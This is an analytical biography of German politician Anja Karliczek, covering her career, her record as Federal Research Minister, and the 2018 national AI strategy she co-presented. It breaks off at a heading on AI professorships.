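# Anja Karliczek: from banking and hospitality to Federal Research Minister

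## Her career: bank, family hotel, Bundestag, ministry and the years since

Anja Karliczek (born 29 April 1971 in Ibbenbüren, North Rhine-Westphalia) is a German politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), the centre-right party of former chancellor Angela Merkel. She has sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, since 2013, and was Federal Minister of Education and Research in Merkel's fourth cabinet from 14 March 2018 to 8 December 2021. She had worked in banking, the hotel trade and pensions policy but had no background in research, and opinions differed from the start on how much that mattered. During her term, the government adopted its AI Strategy in November 2018, and Münster, next to her constituency, won a €500 million battery research centre. How that decision was made is still disputed.

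### Two trades and a degree

Karliczek grew up in Tecklenburg, a small hill town near Ibbenbüren, and after school began an apprenticeship at Deutsche Bank in Osnabrück. German apprenticeships combine paid work in a firm with classes at a vocational school and end in an examination. She qualified as a *Bankkauffrau* (bank clerk) and left the bank in 1993 for her family's hotel. EveryPolitician, a database of office-holders that draws on Wikidata, also lists her as a *Hotelfachfrau*, the equivalent qualification in the hotel trade.

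She earned her degree later, studying business administration from 2003 to 2008 at the FernUniversität in Hagen, Germany's state distance-learning university, while working full time. She graduated with the title *Diplom-Kauffrau*. Her thesis dealt with the tax advantages for employers of transferring pension obligations. A German employer that promises its staff a company pension directly has to carry the promise on its books as a debt, which can run for decades. It can instead pay an outside fund or insurer to take the promise over. Whether the transfer is worthwhile depends a good deal on how much of the payment the firm can deduct from tax, how quickly, and what happens to the reserve it has already built up. Five years after finishing the thesis, she was working on company pensions in parliament.

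### From Tecklenburg to the Bundestag

She joined the CDU in 1998 and became chair of its Tecklenburg branch in 2011. Her political work was mainly local until 2013, according to *Germany*, a note on the new 2018 government by the Academic Cooperation Association, a Brussels body concerned with international higher education.

In September 2013 she won the constituency of Steinfurt III, which Dieter Jasper had held before her. She won it again in 2017, 2021 and 2025, although her party lost the chancellorship in the 2021 election. German voters cast one vote for a local candidate and one for a party list, and the local candidate with the most votes wins the constituency. Under an electoral law first applied in 2025, a constituency winner can go without a seat if the party's share of the list vote does not entitle it to enough seats. Twenty-three winners missed out under this rule, but Karliczek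 kept her seat.

In her programme for the 2021 election, *Einfach gesagt* ("Put simply"), Karliczek (2021) addressed these voters in deliberately easy German and tied national questions to local ones. She wanted lorries and buses to run on hydrogen, which the Steinfurt district had won public money to try out. She wrote that farmers earned too little for their work and that better machines would help. After the floods of July 2021, she wanted more equipment for the fire brigades and relief services, and large water tanks for dry summers. She argued that some electricity would have to come from Africa, because Germany could not produce enough of its own and many people disliked having more wind turbines near them. She put schools and vocational training first in the programme, ahead of research.

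In parliament she joined the Finance Committee and stayed on it until 2018. She was rapporteur on two subjects for the CDU/CSU, the joint parliamentary group of her party and its Bavarian sister party. This meant following those subjects for the group, working through drafts and dealing with the other groups' rapporteurs. Her first subject was occupational and funded pensions, which are paid from invested savings, whereas the state scheme pays today's pensioners from today's contributions. The main reform of those years was a 2017 law that allowed employers and unions to agree on company pension schemes in which the employer guarantees only the contribution, not the size of the eventual pension, and so has no long-term obligation. Her other subject was employee shareholding, where tax policy matters because the tax office counts it as pay when an employee receives shares below their market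 price.

ACA described her early parliamentary work slightly differently, as covering economic policy, smaller firms, family matters and the balance between work and home. The two descriptions are compatible, since she belonged to the MIT, the CDU/CSU's pro-business wing, and company pensions concern smaller firms as much as large ones. Neither description includes education or research.

In 2017 she rose to become a deputy to Michael Grosse-Brömer, the group's chief whip (in German, its "first parliamentary secretary"). The whips organise the group's business in the chamber and try to make sure that its members turn up and vote together. The post gave her a seat on the Council of Elders, where the groups settle the Bundestag's daily agenda and share out the committee chairs. When Merkel picked her for the cabinet, she had been in parliament for four and a half years, the last of them close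 to the group's leadership, but few people outside Berlin had probably heard of her.

In June 2017 the Bundestag legalised same-sex marriage in a free vote. Karliczek voted against it, as did most of the CDU/CSU. She questioned the decision again in a television interview in November 2018, when she was a minister, and drew criticism for it.

### The ministry and the limits of its powers

The government she joined took almost half a year to form. Merkel first tried to form a coalition with the Greens and the liberal FDP, but the FDP walked out. The Social Democrats, who had said on election night that they would not govern with the CDU/CSU again, then agreed to do so. Karliczek, aged 46, succeeded Johanna Wanka as minister on 14 March 2018. ACA wrote in its report on the new cabinet that she had "no track record in education and research issues".

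Karliczek had less power over education than her title implied. Germany's 16 states, the Länder, run the schools and universities. They employ the teachers, set the curricula and pay most of the universities' operating costs. A federal education minister cannot change a timetable, open a school or appoint a professor.

ACA went further and called higher education and research together an "exclusive competence of the Länder". That is nearly true of schools and the running of universities, but it is wrong about research. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, allows the federal parliament to legislate on the promotion of research and the federal government and the Länder to fund research jointly. The federal side pays about 90 per cent of the public core funding of the Helmholtz Association, which runs the big national research centres, and of Fraunhofer, which does applied research with industry.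 It pays roughly half for the Max Planck Society, which does much of Germany's basic research. An agreement called the Pact for Research and Innovation fixes how much these budgets grow each year. The research ministry (BMBF, after its German initials) also runs its own programmes, in which universities, institutes and companies compete for grants on subjects the ministry chooses. A minister has more freedom over these programmes than over any other part of the job.

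Federal and Länder ministers negotiate joint funding in the Joint Science Conference, where Karliczek was a member as research minister. The federal side casts 16 votes as a block, each of the 16 Länder casts one, and a decision needs at least 29. The federal minister therefore needs the support of at least 13 Länder, and the Länder cannot pass a decision without the federal side. Her office also gave her seats in the senates of the Max Planck Society, Helmholtz and the Leibniz Association, a further group of jointly funded institutes.

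The federal government has a few clear powers in education. It legislates on student grants, known as BAföG, and has paid for them in full since 2015. It also regulates the in-company part of apprenticeships, while the Länder are responsible for vocational schools. At the end of Karliczek's first year in office, *DSW Journal* (2018), the magazine of the Deutsches Studentenwerk, the national association for student services, put an interview with her on its cover. The four topics it announced included student grants, vocational training and federal powers.

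Outside those areas, the federal government faced what Germans call the cooperation ban. A 2006 constitutional reform had largely barred it from funding schools and had limited its university funding to temporary projects. Since 2015, an amendment has allowed permanent federal funding of universities if the Länder agree. In 2019, during Karliczek's term, another amendment let the federal government help pay for school infrastructure everywhere. The Digitalpakt Schule, a federal programme of several billion euros for school networks and devices, rests on that amendment. But the money could pay only for equipment, not teachers, and the Länder and local authorities decided how to spend it.

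In her 2021 programme, Karliczek listed the Digitalpakt as something she had worked for, alongside a two-year, €2 billion programme of tutoring and leisure activities to help children catch up after the pandemic school closures. Part of that money reached the Länder as a larger share of value-added tax, which the federal government cannot tie to a purpose. A federal minister can announce and fund such a programme, but the result depends on the 16 Länder governments. Any judgement of her record on schools has to allow for this, though it is a weaker excuse for her record on research.

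Her term ended on 8 December 2021, when Olaf Scholz's government took office without the CDU/CSU. The BMBF's *Bettina Stark-Watzinger wants to move quickly on project launch* (2021) records the handover to her successor at the ministry's Berlin office that day. In 2025 responsibility for education moved to the family ministry, and the BMBF became the Ministry of Research, Technology and Space. EveryPolitician lists Karliczek under that newer title, which did not exist while she was in office.

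### Tourism, a state coalition and a women's association

After leaving government, she joined the Bundestag's committees on the environment and on tourism rather than returning to research policy. She became her group's spokeswoman on tourism, a field she knew from the hotel. The Bundestag's (2024) report on the tourism committee's work from 2021 onwards shows her as one of five CDU/CSU members on the 19-member committee. Another CDU member, Jana Schimke, chaired the committee, and a third, Michael Donth, handled procedure for the group, leaving Karliczek to speak for it on policy.

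The committee spends much of its time on subjects it chooses itself. In that term it held 86 meetings, 29 of them public hearings with outside experts. The first, in April 2022, covered how hotels, restaurants and travel agents could restart after the pandemic, which had caused the industry's worst slump since the war. In June the committee asked how the same businesses were managing now that the government's pandemic aid had ended. Other hearings covered the national tourism strategy and the conflict between visitors and nature conservation.

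Karliczek returned to research policy once, at the state level, where responsibility for universities lies. After the North Rhine-Westphalian election of May 2022, the CDU under Hendrik Wüst negotiated a coalition with the Greens, and she led her party's side in the working group on research, innovation and digitisation. She took no post in the new state government and stayed in the Bundestag.

In October 2023 she became president of the German Catholic Women's Association (KDFB), which was founded in 1903 and has about 130,000 members, according to its *Jahresbericht 2024/2025*. In her foreword to the report, Karliczek wrote that it was good to see how readiness for dialogue, openness and solidarity mark the association, "auch bei unterschiedlichen Positionen" (even where positions differ). The KDFB also lobbies. Its entry in the Lobbyregister, the public register of groups that seek to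 influence federal politics, reports spending of between €160,001 and €170,000 on this work in 2025, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). The entry, dated 30 June 2026, lists Karliczek as president and as a member of the Bundestag.

After the early election of February 2025, the CDU/CSU returned to government under Friedrich Merz. Karliczek did not return to the cabinet, but in May she became chair of the tourism committee, by then reduced to 14 members, with the Social Democrat Stefan Zierke as her deputy. The Bundestag's *Ausschuss für Tourismus*, a profile of the committee from June 2025, sets out a wide remit: lower taxes on restaurants, fair competition for travel agents, staff shortages, the rights of passengers whose flight is late or whose tour operator fails, and the effect of a warming climate on seasonal sports. The committee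 can question experts and demand reports from the government, but another committee takes the lead on much of its business. For example, a June 2026 agenda, signed by Karliczek as chair, lists a European Commission report on ten years of the EU's culture programme, with the culture committee in charge and the tourism committee advising (Bundestag, 2026).

She has also returned to tax policy. Table.Briefings' *Berichterstatterliste Arbeitsgruppe Finanzen*, a list of who covers what in the CDU/CSU's finance working group, shows that she covers incentives for employees to work longer hours and the tax treatment of trade union members.

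## The argument over her appointment, and her record on education and research

### What critics and defenders said in 2018

Karliczek fitted Merkel's wish for a younger cabinet. *Merkel's next cabinet part of a youth trend* (2018), a report by Germany's international broadcaster DW, gave the median age of the new ministers as 49, five years below the previous figure. This explains why Merkel chose a newcomer, but not why she gave her the research ministry. People in research policy hardly knew Karliczek, and the Science Media Center called her "eine weithin Unbekannte" (largely unknown) in *Forschungspolitik der Großen Koalition* (2018).

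Her critics compared her with Johanna Wanka. In *Science politics as a playground for party politics*, the science writer Lars Jaeger noted that Wanka had come to the job having been a mathematics professor, the head of a university and twice a Land science minister. He compared the titles of their theses, Wanka's on boundary value problems in potential theory and Karliczek's on pension obligations, and asked whether Karliczek would let a theoretical physicist run her hotel. His more serious argument was that governments steer technologies such as gene editing and AI too slowly because few politicians know where the science stands, and that this appointment made the problem worse. He saw Merkel's recommendation, that Karliczek would "also have a big heart for science", as an admission. He also blamed the Social Democrats, who had campaigned on education and science and then preferred other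 ministries.

Her defenders pointed to her vocational training, her business experience and her outsider's view. Their best argument is that officials and panels of scientists judge the grant applications, while the minister secures money from the finance ministry, negotiates with the Länder and sets priorities. Several years of work on tax and pensions policy are not obviously worse preparation for that than a chair in mathematics. Jaeger was also wrong to write that Karliczek had never had anything to do with education. She had qualified to train apprentices in the hotel and held a management post there from 1994 until she entered the Bundestag, according to the author's note in Karliczek (2020), *Wissenschaftskommunikation ist Brückenbau*, a book chapter on science communication. The defence is weakest when Karliczek is compared with Wanka, who knew universities from the inside and had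 also run ministries.

The heads of the research organisations stayed out of the argument over her appointment. When the Science Media Center asked them in March 2018 what the new government had to get right, they discussed the coalition agreement, not the minister. They welcomed its plans to extend the Pact for Research and Innovation, give companies tax relief for research and set up an agency for breakthrough inventions. Horst Hippler, who spoke for the university rectors, said the universities' core funding had fallen far behind. Reimund Neugebauer of Fraunhofer doubted that the €2 billion or so reserved over four years would pay for all the plans. Their answers are a fair standard for judging her term because they gave them before she had done anything as minister.

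In her first speech as minister, on 22 March, Karliczek (2018) did not mention the criticism, though one passage reads like a reply to it. She told the Bundestag that what counts in the end is what people make of a qualification, whatever its type, and she made equal standing for vocational and academic education one of her central aims. She said she had gone into politics because her area lacked suitable childcare. She also wanted people to notice in their daily lives what researchers discover. She was blunter about this in an interview with the weekly *Die Zeit*, quoted in a Deutscher Bundestag paper, where she said that science had to come out of its "Kämmerchen" (little chamber) and explain what its work was for and what risks it carried.

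### The call for a pause and the ten-year settlement

Three months into the job, Karliczek told the science magazine *Spektrum* that fast-growing systems need at some point to "pause and consolidate". Times Higher Education's *New German minister signals research budget restraint* (2018) reported the interview abroad. The research organisations' budgets were due to rise by 3 per cent a year until 2020, and the coalition had agreed to continue the increases after that. Karliczek said that the coming years would not be about more money, except in areas such as AI, and that the ministry could not keep growing as it had over the past 12 years. She wanted research organisations to account for themselves better and to work more closely with business and society.

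The pause did not affect the research organisations. On 3 May 2019 the Joint Science Conference (GWK) agreed to raise their budgets by 3 per cent a year from 2021 to 2030, a period twice as long as in earlier rounds. That compounds to about a third over the decade, before inflation. The GWK's announcement, *Neue Ziele für das Wissenschaftssystem* (2019), put the extra money at around €17 billion. The money goes to Helmholtz, Max Planck, Fraunhofer, Leibniz and the German Research Foundation (DFG), which awards grants mainly to university researchers. For the first time, the organisations also signed target agreements, covering areas such as riskier research, links with companies and the number of women in senior posts, and they must report regularly on their progress. Karliczek had asked for this accountability in June 2018, but she had also asked for restraint, which she did not get.

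It is unclear how much of this was her doing. In Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft's *Eine wichtige Weichenstellung für die deutsche Wissenschaft* (2019), Otmar Wiestler, the president of Helmholtz, called the settlement a great success for Karliczek and for Eva Quante-Brandt, the Bremen senator who chaired the conference. His praise is unsurprising, since his organisation was about to receive the money. Before Karliczek took office, the coalition parties had already promised to continue the Pact. In SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *GWK-Einigung* (2019), the Social Democrats claimed credit for another part of the package, the decision to make federal money for university teaching permanent.

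The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wissenschaft, Forschung und Kunst* (2019) gives a more useful account, from the Länder side. It records what Theresia Bauer, the state's Green science minister, told the committee each side had won. For years the federal government had paid the annual increases alone, which had pushed its share of the Max Planck budget above the original half. It now wanted the old shares back, and the Länder agreed to return to them step by step from 2024. The Länder had also wanted the university teaching money to rise every year, but the federal government agreed only to two fixed increases, in 2021 and 2024. In return, the Länder kept federal targets out of university teaching. Bauer added that 3 per cent is less generous than it sounds, because it has to cover pay rises.

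On this evidence, the federal negotiators, led by Karliczek, bargained hard over who would pay, while the growth rate was hardly in dispute. A former finance politician might well care about the return to the old funding shares, and securing it did not require a research background.

The universities did less well. From 2021 the federal government and the Länder each paid €1.88 billion a year towards teaching, and from 2024 €2.05 billion, according to Physik Journal (2019). Bernhard Kempen, president of the university teachers' association, complained there that the gap between universities and research institutes would keep widening because only the institutes got an annual increase. He also regretted that a separate fund for better teaching had shrunk from €200 million to €150 million a year. Karliczek replied that the federal contribution would do a great deal for the universities and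 that she expected them to use it to create more permanent jobs. Hippler's 2018 request was half met, because the money no longer ran out every few years but still did not catch up.

Merkel and the heads of the Länder signed the agreements on 6 June 2019. Defending her ministry's 2020 budget that November, Karliczek (2019) spoke of more than €160 billion for science over ten years. The figure is right. In a newsletter, the Dutch government (Rijksoverheid) broke it down into €120 billion for the Pact and €41.5 billion for university teaching. But most of this money continues existing spending, and the €17 billion better reflects what the research organisations gained.

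In the same speech Karliczek answered Ekin Deligöz, a Green budget specialist, by asking where Deligöz thought €18.3 billion was going. It was the ministry's largest budget ever, and Karliczek said that spending on education and research had risen by 140 per cent under Merkel, which works out at roughly 6 per cent a year. But in March 2018 she had put the ministry's budget at €17.6 billion, so it had grown by only 4 per cent in total since she arrived. School computers and the new tax relief were funded from other budgets, which makes the contrast less sharp. Still, growth in the ministry's own budget did slow, much as she had said it would.

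### Schools, students and apprentices

The digital pact for schools was the largest project she inherited. Wanka had begun the negotiations, as Karliczek acknowledged in her first speech, and the plan was to spend €5 billion, €3.5 billion of it before the next election. The pact needed a constitutional amendment, which required two-thirds majorities in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder. The Bundestag approved the amendment in November 2018, but the Bundesrat blocked it, mainly because of a clause that would have obliged the Länder to match future federal money euro for euro. The two chambers reached a compromise in February 2019, and the pact started in May, more than a year after she had expressed confidence that it would soon be ready.

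To get the money to schools, each Land wrote its own funding rules. All 16 had published them by November 2019, four months before the pandemic closed the schools. In *Rede zum Etatentwurf 2021 für das BMBF*, Kai Gehring (2020), the Greens' spokesman on research, accused Karliczek and her CDU predecessors of having slept through digital education. The following March, Karliczek (2021) conceded that the pact had been slow to start and that head teachers kept telling her the money reached them too slowly. She added that it had grown to €6.5 billion, and that the federal government was now buying laptops for pupils and teachers and paying for technicians, all of which were tasks of the Länder and local authorities. Both had a point, because federal ministers had been promising such a programme since 2016, but no minister could deliver it quickly when it needed 16 separate sets of rules.

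Karliczek could act alone on student grants. The reform she brought through the Bundestag in May 2019 cost €1.3 billion (Karliczek, 2019). It raised the maximum BAföG grant from €735 to €861 a month and the housing supplement by 30 per cent. Students receive half of the support as a loan, and under the reform they repay it in at most 77 instalments of up to €130, so nobody owes more than about €10,000. When critics said the increases still did not cover big-city rents, she replied that BAföG was the wrong tool for a housing shortage and that the Länder should build more student housing.

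Gehring objected that the money reached too few people. In October 2020 he said that only 11 per cent of students received BAföG and that no earlier coalition had run it down so far. Albert Rupprecht of the CDU/CSU twice shouted back that the coalition had put in €1.3 billion more. That was true, but the reform had also promised to bring many more young people back into the scheme, and the number of recipients fell again in 2020.

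The pandemic exposed the same gap. Many students had no claim to BAföG and lived on part-time jobs in bars and shops. From June 2020 the ministry offered them emergency grants of up to €500 a month, depending on their bank balance. It let the scheme lapse at the end of September, weeks before lectures began, and Gehring attacked the decision the next day. The ministry restarted the grants in November, after the second lockdown had closed the bars again, and continued them until September 2021. By restarting them, it was almost certainly conceding that students still needed the help.

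Karliczek's legislation fitted her background best in vocational training. A reform of the Vocational Training Act, which cleared the Bundesrat at the end of November 2019, introduced a minimum wage for apprentices and three levels of further training, the highest equivalent to a master's degree. Two weeks later Karliczek (2019) presented a second law, with an extra €350 million over the legislative term for people training as master craftsmen, nursery teachers or specialist nurses. It raised the grants, cut the loan share and cancelled the remaining debt of those who went on to start a business. Gehring complained that more young people were failing to find a training place and that he had heard her praise the system often enough, but he did not attack these laws. New apprenticeships fell by 11 per cent in 2020, mostly because of the pandemic. In March 2021 she proposed supporting summer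 work placements to help firms and school-leavers find each other.

### Vaccines, public trust and short contracts

In 2020 her ministry set up a €750 million programme to speed up German vaccines against Covid-19. It offered up to €375 million to BioNTech, up to €252 million to CureVac and a smaller sum to IDT Biologika. BioNTech's vaccine, developed with the American company Pfizer, became the first to win approval in the EU, on 21 December 2020. BioNTech had started work in January 2020 and was already running its large final trial when the ministry announced the grant in September, so the money helped with testing and production rather than the invention. CureVac's first candidate proved less than 50 per cent effective, and the company withdrew it. Backing three companies was still sensible, since nobody knew in the summer of 2020 which would succeed.

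Karliczek had been asking scientists to explain themselves since her first weeks in office, and the pandemic made this more urgent. In her 2020 chapter, she cited a 2018 survey in which 54 per cent of Germans said they trusted science, but only 40 per cent believed that scientists worked for the good of society. In the same survey, 56 per cent found it hard to judge information when scientists disagreed. She wanted researchers to describe science as a process of trial and revision and to admit openly what they do not know. She also wanted communication to count in training, careers and funding decisions. The funding proposal, which Research Professional News also reported, is the most contentious. If a panel gives marks for public outreach, a well-presented project can beat a better one, and some good research is very hard to present. Karliczek defends the freedom of research at some length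 in the chapter but does not address this objection.

A short film made by her ministry caused the largest protest of her term. It used a fictional biologist called Hanna to explain the law on fixed-term academic contracts, which lets universities employ researchers on such contracts for up to six years before the doctorate and, in most subjects, six years after it. The film presented the resulting turnover of staff as good for innovation. In June 2021 thousands of researchers replied under the hashtag #IchBinHanna ("I am Hanna") with accounts of one short contract after another, often into their forties.

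Nicole Gohlke of the Left Party took the complaint to the Bundestag on 24 June and demanded an end to permanent insecurity. Karliczek (2021) called the accounts moving and the law a scapegoat. She argued that the law limits how long a university can keep someone on temporary contracts but forces no university to use them. If the posts were permanent, she said, the next generation would find them occupied. She added that two-thirds of people with doctorates work outside science within a year and earn well. In her view, anyone who wanted more permanent posts should ask the universities and the Länder that pay for them. She promised to return to the law if an evaluation due in spring 2022 showed that it had failed.

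Most of this is correct, but two remarks Bauer made to her committee in 2019 weaken it. She thought it unfair that the law makes people leave after a set time, supposedly for their own protection, and noted that only the federal government could change it and had no plans to. She also said that the federal side had long considered tying its new money for teaching to permanent posts, but had dropped the idea because it could not tell individual universities how to spend the money. Karliczek therefore entered the 2021 debate with an "expectation" she had no means of enforcing. Her critics have been disappointed too, because her successor's attempt to reform the law failed when the governing coalition broke up in November 2024.

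### The milk churn and the marriage interview

Many Germans remember Karliczek more for two remarks from November 2018 than for any of this. In the first, she said that 5G, the new mobile phone standard, was "nicht an jeder Milchkanne notwendig" (not necessary at every milk churn), as the FDP, the liberal opposition party, quoted her in *Für den Generationswechsel* (2018). Farmers, who hoped to steer machinery by mobile data, were among those who protested. *Staying connected* (2021), an article from FAU, the university in Erlangen and Nuremberg, still asked whether she had meant to signal to the network operators that the state would not insist on rural coverage.

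Even if she had, there is no good reason to think she influenced the licence terms. The President's Chamber of the Federal Network Agency, the telecoms regulator, set them in consultation with an advisory board. The chamber published a draft for comment in September and sent the board the final version on 16 November. Bundesnetzagentur's *Kernpunkte Frequenzvergaberegeln* (2018) lists the duties it imposed: fast mobile internet for 98 per cent of households in every Land by the end of 2022, and from each operator 1,000 5G stations and 500 more in areas with no coverage. The industry association Bitkom (2018) called these duties excessive, whereas her remark would have led to lighter ones.

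Her position also had a technical basis. The frequencies on offer carry a lot of data over short distances, so they suit towns and factories better than fields. The FDP made the same point in the statement in which it mocked her, and proposed better 4G coverage for the countryside. But she represented a rural constituency, and many people in the countryside heard only that they would have to wait.

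The second remark did more to support the case against her appointment. In an interview with the news channel n-tv, she said that parliament had rushed the 2017 vote on same-sex marriage, and that there were no long-term studies of children raised by same-sex parents. Her opposition to the law was a political position shared by most of her parliamentary group, but her claim about the research was false. DW (2018) reported that the families minister, Franziska Giffey, immediately corrected her, saying that studies existed and had found that such children develop just as well. A minister with a research background could have made the same mistake, but her critics had feared that she lacked the habit of checking the literature before speaking.

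### How her term looked at its end

University teachers rated Karliczek poorly. In Deutscher Hochschulverband's *Wissenschaftsminister des Jahres* (2021), a poll by Kempen's association, members graded how well science ministers suited their office on the German school scale, from 1 (ideal) to 6 (worst conceivable). She got 4.39, the second-worst result, against an average of 3.24. Respondents said she lacked leadership and expertise, though they did not doubt her commitment. Only 3,575 of the 33,000 members took part, and those with a grievance may well have been more likely to respond. The poll also provides little support for the idea that a minister needs an academic career, since the best-rated minister, Armin Willingmann, and the worst, Konrad Wolf, were both professors.

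In a speech on 1 October 2020, Gehring called her a brake on progress and asked whether her record or that of the transport minister, Andreas Scheuer, was worse. He said that the era of large budget increases was over, as she herself had announced in June 2018. He also said that she had no adequate answer to climate change and had turned down his party's programme for climate research. In 2019 she had said that the government would raise spending on such research by half, to about €2.3 billion over the term. Gehring concluded that the ministry needed airing after 15 years under the CDU.

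Karliczek gave her own account of her record in the Bundestag on 25 June 2021, the day after the #IchBinHanna debate. "We have delivered," she said, and claimed four successes (Karliczek, 2021). One was a broader system for supporting innovation, which the research organisations had wanted in 2018. Companies could now claim tax relief for research, and the agency for breakthrough inventions was under way. Martin Stratmann of Max Planck had asked that politicians leave this agency alone, but a law loosening the ministries' control over it came only at the end of 2023. Karliczek also listed a clear priority for new technologies such as hydrogen and quantum computing, and better digital skills, since every apprentice would now learn about digital technology and sustainability.

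The claim she put first is the weakest. She said Germany had come markedly closer to its goal of spending 3.5 per cent of national income on research and development by 2025. By her own figure, the share was 3.1 per cent in 2018, and it was still about 3.1 per cent in 2021.

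## The 2018 AI strategy and her public views on artificial intelligence

### From key points to cabinet decision

When Karliczek called for restraint in research spending in June 2018, she made an exception for AI. The coalition parties had agreed to make Germany a world leader in AI research, and Merkel had held a hearing with experts in May. On 18 July the cabinet settled the outline of a national plan. The German Federal Government's *Key points for a Federal Government Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) set the main goal of making "AI made in Germany" a quality mark recognised worldwide. The ministers were more cautious about funding, requiring each ministry to pay for its measures out of its own budget. They would fund new AI professorships only as far as the Basic Law allowed.

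Over the next four months the government collected 109 written comments from associations, companies and other bodies and held six expert forums, according to the government website de.digital. Karliczek then submitted the AI Strategy jointly with Peter Altmaier, the economy minister, and Hubertus Heil, the labour minister, and the cabinet adopted it on 15 November 2018. The strategy aimed to make Germany and Europe world leaders in developing and using AI, which would keep German industry competitive. It also aimed to ensure that AI was developed and used responsibly, for the good of society, and to give AI a firm ethical, legal and cultural place in society through broad public debate and active policy.

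The German federal government earmarked €3 billion for the period to 2025. Its summary, *AI*, said that most of the money would go into research and that the government expected private investors to contribute the same amount.

The three ministers divided the work by portfolio. Altmaier's ministry looked after business, for example by sending "AI trainers" to small and medium-sized firms. Heil's dealt with jobs and retraining, and planned an observatory to study how AI was changing work. Karliczek's was responsible for research. It was to bring about at least 100 additional professorships, expand and link the existing AI research centres, and set up a programme for early-career researchers.

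Her part had the largest budget. Her ministry answered written questions about the AI Strategy from opposition groups in the Bundestag, and its replies are a good record of how it defended the plan. In a 2019 reply to the Greens, the federal government listed what each ministry had budgeted for AI that year (Bundesregierung, 2019). Hers had €61.5 million, Altmaier's just under €30 million and Heil's less than €1 million.

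### What she said about AI

Karliczek gave her fullest account of her views in a short speech to the Bundestag on 15 February 2019. In *Zur Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz*, Karliczek (2019) said that AI was changing how people live and work. It could bring faster and better-targeted treatment for diseases such as cancer, make roads safer and help with the shift to renewable energy. She then explained the strategy as four pillars.

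The first was the economy. She argued that smaller firms in particular should learn to use AI through close cooperation between researchers and companies, because otherwise Germany could not keep up with the United States and China. The second was talent. She called the international competition "in erster Linie ein Wettbewerb um Talente" (above all a competition for talent), and the 100 professorships were meant to help Germany compete. The third was cooperation. She wanted to link the four new centres in Berlin, Munich, Dortmund and Tübingen with the older German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the big-data centres in one network. She also wanted to work more closely with France on AI in general and with Japan on self-driving cars.

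The fourth pillar was values. Karliczek said Germany was not China and would never accept total control by the state, but it was not the United States either and would go its own way. Its guide would be "unserem christlichen Menschenbild" (our Christian view of the human person), and all technological progress had to come second to it. In CDU politics the phrase stands for the belief that every individual has a dignity that no state or majority can take away. She linked it to the Basic Law, then about to turn 70, and to human dignity, personal rights and individual freedom. She said AI had to serve people, and she wanted European countries, and if possible all democracies, to agree on shared values as "Leitplanken" (guard rails) for the technology.

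The principle is clear enough, but she named no use of AI that she would forbid and did not explain what was wrong with the American way. This may be partly because other ministers were mostly responsible for AI rules. The justice and interior ministries were responsible for the Data Ethics Commission, an expert panel that proposed in October 2019 that rules should depend on how risky a system is.

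The speech ended with the announcement that AI would be the theme of the 2019 "Science Year". The research ministry has chosen a theme for each Science Year since 2000 and paid for events about it around the country. Karliczek opened the AI year in Berlin on 19 March. In the press release, BMBF's *KI* (2019), she said that people should recognise and seize AI's opportunities, and that research also helped to cushion possible risks. AI should be made "von Menschen für Menschen" (by people for people), she said, repeating a line she had used when the cabinet adopted the strategy. The ministry funded 19 projects, and a ship toured with an exhibition on AI.

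That October she promoted "Mensch, Maschine!" (Human, Machine!), a board game for schools that Paderborn University and the Deutsche Telekom foundation helped develop. In radio clips distributed by Presseportal (2019), she admitted that the subject was not all that easy and said teachers therefore needed well-made materials. This fits her wider wish for scientists to explain themselves in public.

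Total state control was the only danger she named in the February speech. She posed "Was sind die Risiken?" (What are the risks?) as a question for the public debate but did not answer it. She said nothing there about biased automated decisions, job losses or criminal misuse. Her colleagues and her own officials had been more specific. The July key points mentioned unlawful discrimination and the manipulation of AI systems. In November, Heil predicted that AI would replace 1.3 million jobs by 2025 and create 2.1 million others. Two weeks before the speech, her ministry wrote in its answer to the Greens that people must not become mere objects of decisions in which AI plays a part.

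Karliczek did not mention in the speech or in her Science Year statements that people might lose control of AI, or that systems might become more capable than humans. No statement by her on either subject, from her time in office or since, is easy to find, though this is not evidence of what she thinks about them.

### Was it enough money, and for what?

The amount drew criticism on the day of the launch. In *Merkel launches digital transformation initiative*, Brady (2018) wrote for DW that Germany had "barely shaken its piggy bank" compared with its competitors. She noted that France planned to spend €1.5 billion over five years and that China wanted a state-funded AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030.

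The French figure does not support her. It comes to €300 million a year, while Germany's €3 billion over seven years is about €430 million a year. Since Germany's economy is roughly 40 per cent larger than France's, the two countries were spending about the same relative to the size of their economies. The Chinese figure is a target for the size of an industry, so it cannot be compared with a research budget. But China and the United States were certainly spending far more than Germany, and the Greens raised this with the government. The government replied that the €3 billion was federal money only, that the Länder and companies would add to it, and that public spending could not replace private investment. It added that most American federal money for AI was in the defence budget. These points do not remove the gap, because the large American technology companies were also investing far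 more than German ones.

It was unclear how much of the €3 billion was new money. The Greens asked for a breakdown by year, and by new and existing programmes, but the government could not give one and said it would settle the division in later budget rounds. The government spoke of €500 million in the 2019 budget to strengthen AI funding, but only €50 million of that could be spent in 2019. The other €450 million was permission to enter into commitments for later years. In February 2019 the whole sum was still frozen because the ministries had not yet agreed on a joint plan for it.

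The opposition also complained that nobody would be able to tell whether the strategy had worked. The Greens said it lacked priorities, dates and indicators. The FDP cited the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank on technology policy, which had blamed the failings of earlier digital plans on vague goals. The government countered in its answer to the FDP, *Zukunft des geplanten deutsch-französischen Zentrums für Künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2018), that the strategy had 14 goals and 12 fields of action. It considered detailed criteria for results "wenig zielführend" (not very helpful) for the time being because the field was moving so fast. It told the Greens that prioritising particular uses of AI would only narrow Germany's options.

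The government had a point about priorities. General-purpose language models changed the field a few years later, and a list of favoured industries drawn up in 2018 would probably have missed them. But fast technical change is no reason to leave out dates and budgets. The strategy did set some measurable targets, such as 100 professorships, 50 model projects for the environment and 1,000 contacts with companies a year, and the ministries could have done the same for the rest of it.

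The plan for a joint centre with France shows how loosely the government treated its commitments. The coalition agreement had promised the centre, but by July 2018 the plan had changed to a network of existing institutes. FAZ reported that the government had dropped the centre because choosing a site in Germany was so hard. The government replied that it had never looked for a site and that the network was in no way a substitute. It also argued that a network could start sooner and would strengthen the universities taking part. Those are reasonable arguments for a network, but they do not explain why the coalition had promised a centre.

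### The 100 professorships

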